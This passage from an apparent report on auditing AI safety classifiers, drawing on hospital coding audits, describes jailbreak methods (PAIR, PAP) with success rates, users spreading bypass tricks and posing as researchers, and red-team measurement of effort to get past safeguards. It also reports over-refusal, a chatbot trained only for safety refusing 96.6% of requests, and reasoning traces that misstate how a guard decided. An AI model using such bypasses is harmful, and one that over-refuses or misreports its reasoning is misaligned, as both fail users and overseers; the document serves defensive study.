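When the prevalence θ is 0.005, the uncertainty about recall is multiplied by 0.000025 and barely affects the estimate of prevalence, while the uncertainty about the false-positive rate carries over almost entirely. An operator should therefore use most of the labels on harmless requests. Even with 10,000 labeled harmless requests, the false-positive rate could be anywhere from about 0.8% to 1.2%, and the prevalence anywhere from about 0.28% to 0.72%.

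Much smaller samples can be enough when neither label is rare. In an example from *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a language model grades answers as correct or incorrect, and about 200 human-labelled answers are enough for an interval 10 percentage points wide. An interval that wide would be useless for estimating a prevalence of 0.5%.

As a rule of thumb, Pinterest applies the correction only when the labeller's false-positive rate is more than about a tenth of the measured prevalence. In the example, the false-positive rate is about 70% of the flagged share, so the raw number of flags would be badly misleading.

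No formula can correct a classifier's defect count if the classifier finds nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a language model that checked the work of AI agents in real use and recognized only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect. On one batch, the model reported no defects at all. If such a checker reports a defect in 10% of cases, the true rate could be roughly 29% to 56%, though this range is only a rough illustration.

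The correction also assumes that recall and the false-positive rate haven't changed since the operator measured them. Lee and colleagues prove that a change in prevalence doesn't bias it as long as the judge is as likely as before to accept a truly correct answer, and as likely to accept a truly incorrect one. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this condition can easily fail. Fiedler scored judges by recall minus the false-positive rate, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than chance. On the same set of biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 when it graded answers from one model and 0.09 when it graded answers from another. Using one set of error rates for both models could make the worse model look better. An operator who replaces the chatbot behind a classifier should therefore measure the classifier's error rates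 again.

### Mistakes in the audit and changes after it

Auditors' labels can be wrong too. If auditors catch every real miss among the unflagged requests but wrongly mark 0.1% of harmless requests as harmful, scaling their results up to all 985,550 unflagged requests would give 500 real misses and about 985 false ones. Measured recall would then be 75% instead of 90%.

A second expert can remove many of these errors by reviewing every apparent miss, which takes little work because there are few of them. Similarly, when a measured rate jumps, Pinterest labels the same posts again and sends the most influential violations to experts before accepting that the rise is real. But rechecking only apparent misses can't recover harmful requests that the first labeller marked as harmless. Someone has to relabel a random part of the whole sample to find those.

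The Greek DRG institute rechecked part of its audit. Its examiners found that 26.1% of 46,762 cases needed coding changes, compared with 21.8% in the original audit. If the rechecked cases were typical and the examiners compared them with the hospitals' original codes, the two audits disagreed about at least 4% of cases. The rate of disagreement could be much higher, because disagreements in opposite directions cancel out in the totals.

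An accurate audit can also become outdated when the model underlying a classifier is updated. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied linear probes, which read a language model's internal activations. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, then updated the underlying model without changing the probes. In the worst case, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. In the first part of the study, the rate at least doubled in 8 of 9 comparisons. In the second part, it at least doubled in 2 of 9 and fell by at least half in 1.

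The usual quality score, which measures how well a probe ranks harmful prompts above benign ones, barely moved. An update that raises every prompt's score by the same amount leaves that ranking intact but pushes many benign prompts over the threshold. In the example, a false-positive rate of 15.12% would mean about 150,000 false alarms instead of 9,950. An operator who saw the jump in flags and still assumed a false-positive rate of 1% would calculate that 16% of all requests were harmful. Running a stored set of benign prompts through the new model would show that the jump came from a change in the classifier rather than in the users.

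### Which clinical numbers to borrow

Safety researchers rarely publish the share of wrong labels that change the decision. In hospital audits, it ranges from 29% to 74%, which is a reasonable starting guess for an operator who has no data. The exact value depends on how the categories map to rules. Suppose 15 harm categories fall under three rules, with five categories each. If the classifier chose wrong categories at random, 10 of the 14 possible mistakes, or 71%, would lead to a different rule. If four in five mistakes stayed among categories with the same rule, the share would be 20%. Operators can calculate their own figure from a few hundred labelled mistakes and should replace the hospital range with it as soon as they can.

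Complicated cases probably also produce more errors. In Crete, longer hospital stays needed coding changes about twice as often as stays in general. Long conversations with a chatbot may be harder to classify for similar reasons, so an operator could sample them separately. This is only a guess about where to look, and the factor of two shouldn't be used in any calculation.

The accuracy of clinical coders, roughly 76% to 83% in the studies of diagnoses, is not an estimate of a classifier's recall or false-positive rate. Every hospital stay needs a diagnosis code, so those studies have no equivalent of the 995,000 harmless requests that a classifier should not flag. Precision figures from clinical coding don't apply to a classifier either, because precision depends on how common the errors are. In the Korean hospital program, precision ranged from 3.6% to 24% across three kinds of check.

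Clinical costs are the least useful of all, because a coding error costs somebody a known sum and an auditor can often have it corrected. The Malaysian newborn case still shows how an average can mislead. If such a case turns up once in 464 records on average, a random sample of 464 will miss it about 37% of the time, and the loss estimated from that sample will be far too low. A safety audit that happens to contain no catastrophic request will underestimate the loss in the same way.

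### When users adapt to the classifier

For ordinary use, the expected number of failures is the number of requests times the chance that each one fails. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses this formula, but notes that it assumes independent requests under fixed conditions and doesn't describe people who adapt. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that a failure that looks negligible in training can become much more common when jailbreaks change the model's inputs.

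Suppose that 4,900 of the 5,000 harmful requests come from people who ask plainly, and the classifier catches 4,490 of them. The other 100 come from people who know a trick, and it catches 10. Overall recall is 90%, but recall is only 10% for the people most determined to get through. If someone then posts the trick online and ten times as many people use it, the classifier will catch 4,590 of 5,900 harmful requests. Recall will fall to 78% and misses will rise from 500 to 1,310, even though the classifier hasn't changed. A sampling audit will be slow to reveal the cause, because requests that pass as harmless will probably score low, and the operator labels the smallest share of low-scoring requests.

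In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) measure how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards. Experts on a particular threat write a representative set of harmful requests, and a red team tries to get each one answered. The red team keeps working when the system would have banned them, but the developer adds the time a real user would need to get a new account. The developer then plots the number of harmful requests completed against the time spent.

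The developer then combines this curve with experts' estimates of how long people would keep trying, to calculate how much the chatbot adds to the existing risk. Clymer and colleagues consider novices who have less than $30,000 and spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. If getting around the safeguards takes longer than the chatbot's help would save, most of these people gain nothing by using it.

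This estimate depends on expert judgment about how long an attacker would persist, because nobody can observe that directly. The red team also has to be at least as capable and motivated as the people it stands in for. The curve can shift after release as more people look for ways around the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the red team keep searching after release, and want the developer to fix the safeguards or restrict access before the estimated risk passes a limit set in advance.

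## Which coding practices reduce errors, and do they carry over?

Hospitals have worked for decades to reduce errors in clinical coding, the same problem an operator faces after measuring a classifier's failures. They have redesigned forms, had coders question doctors, followed published rulings on hard cases, used catch-all codes, and audited the results. Most studies of these practices are small, and some measure a hospital's income instead of the accuracy of its codes.

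### Better notes

Surgeons who look inside a knee with a small camera often find more damage than expected. *Development of a New Knee Arthroscopy Operative Proforma* (Habib, Jain and colleagues, 2023) describes a patient with a known cartilage tear on the inner side of the knee. The surgeon found a second tear on the outer side and trimmed both, but the coder recorded only the first, which put the case in a lower-paying group. Of 34 knee operations at two English centres in spring 2019, 17 had the wrong code, and the errors cost £29,325.

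The surgeons' department then introduced a form that follows the steps of the operation, with tick boxes for common and uncommon procedures. In a second audit, 2 of 37 operations had the wrong code, at a cost of £2,654. A fall from 50% to 5% is too large to be due to chance, and the same surgeons and coders took part in both audits. But Habib and colleagues both designed the form and did the recoding that checked it. They also left out operations where surgeons had used the form incorrectly, so the error rate across all operations was probably higher than 5%.

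A similar idea on a respiratory ward shows how a form can lead to upcoding. White and Jawad (2020), in *Clinical Coding Audit*, had senior doctors fill in a cover sheet of diagnoses and common illnesses, and the average payment per patient rose by 11.7%, from £2,875 to £3,212. Nobody checked the new codes against the patients' records. White and Jawad also suggest that unsure doctors should write "treat as" instead of "possible", because coders in England's health service are not allowed to code a "possible" diagnosis. This would make the note easier to code, but the diagnosis would be no more certain.

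A chatbot's operator could likewise use a form to ask users what their purpose is, who owns the system they want to test, and who gave permission. But the thief with the clinic's login page would lie on the form, which a surgeon normally wouldn't do. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) warn in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that attackers often pose as security researchers or students and then press for operational details.

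No published trial seems to have measured whether asking users for their purpose reduces classification errors. Asking would probably help honest users who left out something important, such as the novelist who wanted to know about sleeping tablets. An operator could therefore rely on a stated purpose when a lie would do little harm, and require outside evidence, as vetted access does, when a lie would do a lot of harm.

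### Questions that don't suggest the answer

A coder who asks a doctor what "urosepsis" meant could easily steer the doctor towards the more expensive answer. AHIMA and ACDIS, two American professional bodies for coding and documentation staff, publish *Guidelines for Achieving a Compliant Query Practice* (2026), which are meant to prevent this. A query must cite findings from the record without interpreting them, so a coder may write that the heart rate was 120 but not that the patient had tachycardia, an abnormally fast heartbeat. The query's title may say "respiratory status" but not "acute hypoxic respiratory failure", and the query may never mention payment. A multiple-choice query must let the doctor give an answer that isn't listed, and a yes/no query may not introduce a new diagnosis.

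These rules still allow some steering. One approved example offers only two choices, "chronic respiratory failure" and "other explanation", so a doctor in a hurry could easily pick the named diagnosis.

Hospitals have a financial reason to send queries. *Improving healthcare value* cites a 2016 survey in which 90% of hospitals with programmes to improve documentation reported that payments rose by $1.5 million. In a New York test that looked at accuracy, *Test of an Electronic Program to Query Clinicians About Nonspecific Causes*, Korin, Das and colleagues (2014) asked one hospital's doctors about 29 deaths coded as unspecified pneumonia. The doctors amended 28 of the death certificates, and 27 received a new code.

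A physician at the health department then read the patients' records and agreed with only 3 of the new codes. The message had asked for both the organism and the illness that had made the patient vulnerable, but twelve amendments named the organism and left out the illness. The hospital had also assigned all the queries to a chief resident instead of the doctors who had certified the deaths. If Korin and colleagues had counted only changed codes, the test would have looked almost completely successful.

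A chatbot's clarifying questions can also lead the person answering them. If the chatbot says "I can help if you have permission to test this system", the thief learns exactly what to write. Asking "What is this system, and how did you come to work on it?" reveals less, although the thief can still invent an answer. A refusal that names the missing condition also shows the thief what to write, but hiding the condition makes things harder for the clinic's real developer.

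The coder's query carries over better to the people who label training data. A labeller who doesn't understand a rule can ask the person who wrote the policy, who knows what it was meant to cover and usually gains nothing from either label. No safety study seems to have measured how much such questions improve the labels.

### Rulings on hard cases

American coders have the official guidelines and, for questions these leave open, the official advice in the American Hospital Association's *Coding Clinic*. The resulting distinctions can be fine. AHIMA and ACDIS explain that a coder may record an uncertain diagnosis for a hospital inpatient, and that "possible" marks a diagnosis as uncertain but "unable to determine" doesn't. Conventions also determine which documents coders can use. *Clinical Coders' Perspectives on Pressure Injury Coding in Acute Care Services* describes an Australian coder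 who couldn't code bedsores from wound charts alone because the charts had too little space for a written assessment and plan.

Teaching people the rules helps with some codes more than others. According to *Impact of Coding Curriculum on Dermatology Resident Billing*, a course for dermatology residents cut errors in procedure codes from 21.9% to 3.7%, but their accuracy in choosing the billing level for a visit hardly changed, going from 44.3% to 44.8%. This is probably because a procedure code follows from what the doctor did, while the billing level requires a judgment about how complex the visit was.

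Worked examples might help more with such judgments. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares detailed safety rules to statutes and worked cases to court precedents. In its example, a teacher wants students to attack a simple website that the teacher hosts for the class. A rule against all cyberattacks would block the request, but a worked case could show why a controlled exercise is different.

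Three open models first received the guidance in their prompts, either as a long list of detailed rules or as a few simple principles with illustrative cases. The principles with cases did better on harmful requests in all three models, and the detailed rules made every model less helpful on harmless ones. But both versions made Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, more vulnerable to PAIR, an automated attack that keeps rewording a harmful request. PAIR succeeded 44% of the time without guidance, 72% with the principles and cases, and 78% with the detailed rules.

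Training worked better. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded after each kind of training. PAP is an attack that disguises a harmful request through misrepresentation, and Deepthought is a small model that reasons before it answers.

| Training | Llama 3 8B, PAIR | Llama 3 8B, PAP | Deepthought, PAIR | Deepthought, PAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.4 | 19.4 | 84.0 | 48.7 |
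| Examples based on detailed rules | 38.0 | 15.0 | 79.9 | 39.7 |
| Examples based on simple principles and cases | 30.5 | 12.2 | 78.6 | 31.1 |
| Reinforcement learning with cases | 20.4 | 8.1 | 76.2 | 23.0 |

The last row is case-augmented deliberative alignment. The model loses a point for helping with a harmful request, gets nothing for a bare refusal, and gains a point for a refusal with reasons. Jin and colleagues trained Llama 3 and Deepthought this way on only 500 harmful requests, but neither became more likely to refuse harmless ones. On a test of harmless requests that look dangerous, the share answered rose from 88.0% to 89.1% for Llama 3 and from 88.8% to 91.2% for Deepthought.

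These results support training with cases, but they don't show that the cases caused the improvement, because the version with cases also had much simpler rules. The study didn't test detailed rules with cases or simple principles alone. The models were small, and PAIR still succeeded against Deepthought about three times in four.

The method also differs from *Coding Clinic* in that the model generates its own reasoning from the cases, whereas a published ruling comes from a body with the authority to settle the question for everyone. An operator could do the same by publishing rulings on disputed requests for its labellers and giving the guard model the same text. Llama Guard improved slightly when its prompt included a few examples of each category, which is a hint that this might help.

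### Codes for whatever doesn't fit

The ICD has two kinds of residual code. "Not elsewhere classified" is for a condition that the doctor described but that has no code of its own. "Unspecified" is for a note that lacks the detail a more exact code needs. Coders need both, but they can also use "unspecified" to avoid searching a long chart for that detail.

The New York hospital attributed 16% of its 2010 deaths to pneumonia or influenza, compared with 6.8% across the city. The physician who reviewed the 29 deaths found information in every patient's record that would have changed the reported cause. In Crete, Platis and colleagues list overly general codes among the main errors for stays of more than a day.

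The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a "controversial" label for content whose harmfulness depends on context or on an application's standards. This label is closer to "unspecified" than to a catch-all such as Llama Guard's criminal planning. To find such content, the developers split their training data in half and trained a strict model and a lenient one on each half by changing the mix of safe and unsafe examples. Each pair then labelled the half it had not been trained on, and the developers assigned the "controversial" label wherever the two models disagreed.

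The table shows how F1 scores, in percent, depend on how an operator counts this label. The scores are for a mid-sized version on prompts from two datasets, ToxicChat, whose labels are fairly permissive, and Aegis, whose labels are stricter.

| Treatment of borderline content | ToxicChat | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| No "controversial" label | 71.1 | 86.1 |
| "Controversial" counts as safe | 80.9 | 75.3 |
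| "Controversial" counts as unsafe | 66.2 | 90.9 |

Choosing the right setting for the middle label, lenient or strict, improves the score on both datasets, but the wrong one scores worse than having no middle label. An operator has to choose without knowing the correct labels for its own traffic. Over ten sets of prompts in Alibaba-AAIG's *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), the largest Qwen3Guard model averaged 78.1% with the lenient setting and 77.7% with the strict one. The middle label therefore helps match a known policy, but neither setting is better in general.

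A middle category can also be overused. In the comparison by Harsh and colleagues, counting Qwen Guard's middle category, "controversial", as unsafe raised its recall by 37 percentage points, so the model must have put 37% of the unsafe prompts there.

The label also combines two problems that need different remedies. A person with more context may be able to classify a request that is missing a fact. If applications have different standards, the operator has to write a rule, and sending each case to a reviewer only delays that.

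Escalating requests to slower, more careful reasoning has been tested somewhat, and SingGuard's mixed mode lost little accuracy by using it only for uncertain cases. Escalating to people takes much more time. Reviewing 2% of a million requests at two minutes each would take 667 hours, or about 17 weeks for one person working full time.

### Audits that report back

Azzeri and colleagues recommend that hospitals audit 3.5% to 5% of each month's records in weekly batches, then promptly give each coder a scorecard of recurring mistakes. In Greece, Platis and colleagues describe a cycle in which audits lead to targeted training and new rules. They don't compare error rates before and after, so the study doesn't show how much the cycle helps.

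Better results after such a programme can also be misleading. *Resident-Led Clinical Documentation Improvement in Cardiology* reports that a hospital service's mortality index improved by 30.7% after a programme of teaching and peer review, but the study had no comparison group. Such an index normally divides actual deaths by the number expected from patients' recorded illnesses. Fuller notes raise the expected number, so the index can improve even if no more patients survive.

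Safety developers do something similar when they correct their training labels. The Qwen Team trained models on half of its data and used them to relabel the other half, with a larger model as the teacher. This raised average F1 by 0.5 to 1.1 points. *YuFeng-XGuard* found that relabelling reversed the original safe or unsafe verdict on some samples, and its developers removed a portion of these. Both methods can clean up the data, but they will miss any mistake that the relabelling model shares. Unlike a coder's scorecard, deleting a disputed sample also doesn't show the labeller what to do differently.

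Feedback can do harm if it counts only one kind of mistake. The Qwen Team used its guard model's classifications to train a small chatbot, at first rewarding it only for safety. As measured by another guard model, safe answers rose from 64.7% to 100%, but refusals rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. The test had 2,000 harmful requests and 210 harmless ones. If the refusal rate covers all of them, the chatbot refused at least 135 of the harmless requests. Insurers' chart reviews are similarly one-sided when reviewers look only for missing codes.

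The team then changed the reward to favour helpful answers and penalize both refusals and unsafe answers. The chatbot now refused only 5.3% of requests. By the same count, 98.1% of its answers were safe, although the figure was 86.5% when a larger language model graded them. Most of the requests were harmful, so the chatbot had learned to reply to many of them without giving dangerous help.

### Judging the answer instead of the request

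OpenAI built a training method called safe completion on the same idea and used it for GPT-5. Yuan and colleagues explain the need for it with two questions about setting off a firework charge from a distance. Both asked for the same technical details, but one sounded like an engineering exercise and the other slightly more sinister. OpenAI's earlier model o3 answered the first in full and refused the second.

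Safe-completion training scores the answer for safety and for helpfulness, each from 0 to 1, and multiplies the two:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Suppose a detailed answer to the firework question scores 1.0 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, while a bare refusal scores 0.1 for helpfulness and 1.0 for safety. Both get a combined score of 0.1. A general explanation that points the user to licensed professionals might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1.0 for safety, for a combined score of 0.6. The model therefore learns to give as much help as the policy allows, and a refusal that offers helpful alternatives also gets some credit.

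OpenAI trained two versions of a model that differed only in this part of their training, and human reviewers compared their answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. The reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the model trained to refuse. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful 53% of the time and the other model's 30%, with ties in the rest. The reviewers didn't see OpenAI's policy, so the result doesn't depend on its definition of harm. But in a separate test with automatic grading, the safe-completion model did slightly worse on openly malicious requests for illicit help. Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were mostly less severe.

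The method reduces the damage from misreading a user's intent, since an answer without operational details is of little use to the thief. It works less well when an honest user needs exactly the detail that is dangerous. A general warning about sleeping tablets would protect the person in crisis but wouldn't give the nurse the figure, and a tester the clinic has hired needs a script that works.

Safe completion, like deliberative alignment, still assigns every training prompt a safety category, and a wrong category can teach the model the wrong rule. The model also still has to consider the request, because it should refuse even general information to someone who says they want to blow up a building. *ALTSTEER* (2026) takes a more cautious approach, keeping the line between answering and refusing but making the refusals more constructive.

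An operator who adopts safe completion may also need a different guard model. *YuFeng-XGuard* tests whether guard models let constructive answers through. WildGuard had an F1 of 26%, Llama Guard 4 had 34%, and YuFeng-XGuard had 81%. YuFeng-XGuard's developers ran the test and had trained their model for this task, but the older models' low scores suggest they could block many of the answers that safe completion is meant to produce.

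### Reasoning from the whole policy

A guard model that reads the whole policy, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, can weigh several rules at once instead of relying on categories it learned in training. However, classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better, so OpenAI suggests considering a dedicated classifier for more complex risks.

Adding a rule also seems easier than changing one. In *YuFeng-XGuard*, the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model had an F1 of 0.77 when the researchers added new rules for an online shop. When they widened or narrowed existing categories, its F1 was 0.67 and only 52% of its flags were correct. YuFeng-XGuard had F1 scores of 0.91 and 0.75 on the same tests. This fits SingGuard's difficulty with rules that contradicted its old definition of harm.

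A model's written reasoning is useful to a reviewer but isn't a reliable record of how the model decided. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can contain invented material, including language that doesn't reflect the policy the model was given. YuFeng-XGuard outputs its category first and writes an explanation only on request, so the explanation may justify the category without being the reason the model chose it.

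### Why keep fixed categories?

Auditors need categories to count mistakes. An operator can report that recall on self-harm requests fell from 92% to 88% between two months only if "self-harm" meant the same thing in both. Someone would have to sort free-form explanations into categories before comparing them.

Fixed categories also make inconsistent treatment easier to find. If the system puts two nearly identical requests in different categories, a reviewer can find them with a simple search of the logs and decide which label was right. If it gives both the same category but different responses, the mistake must be in the rule lookup.

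An operator who records a category and the policy's version with each decision can keep these advantages and still judge the answer against the whole policy. *YuFeng-XGuard* comes close to this design. Operators can extend or change its 28 default categories at run time and set a separate threshold for each.

Categories also give people a specific finding to appeal. AHIMA and ACDIS label each of their main requirements so that people can cite it in audit findings and legal proceedings. If a chatbot tells the clinic's developer that it classified the portal request as an unauthorized attack, the developer can dispute that classification. The thief would receive the same message and might reword the request, so the appeal should require evidence from outside the conversation, such as proof that the developer controls the clinic's website.
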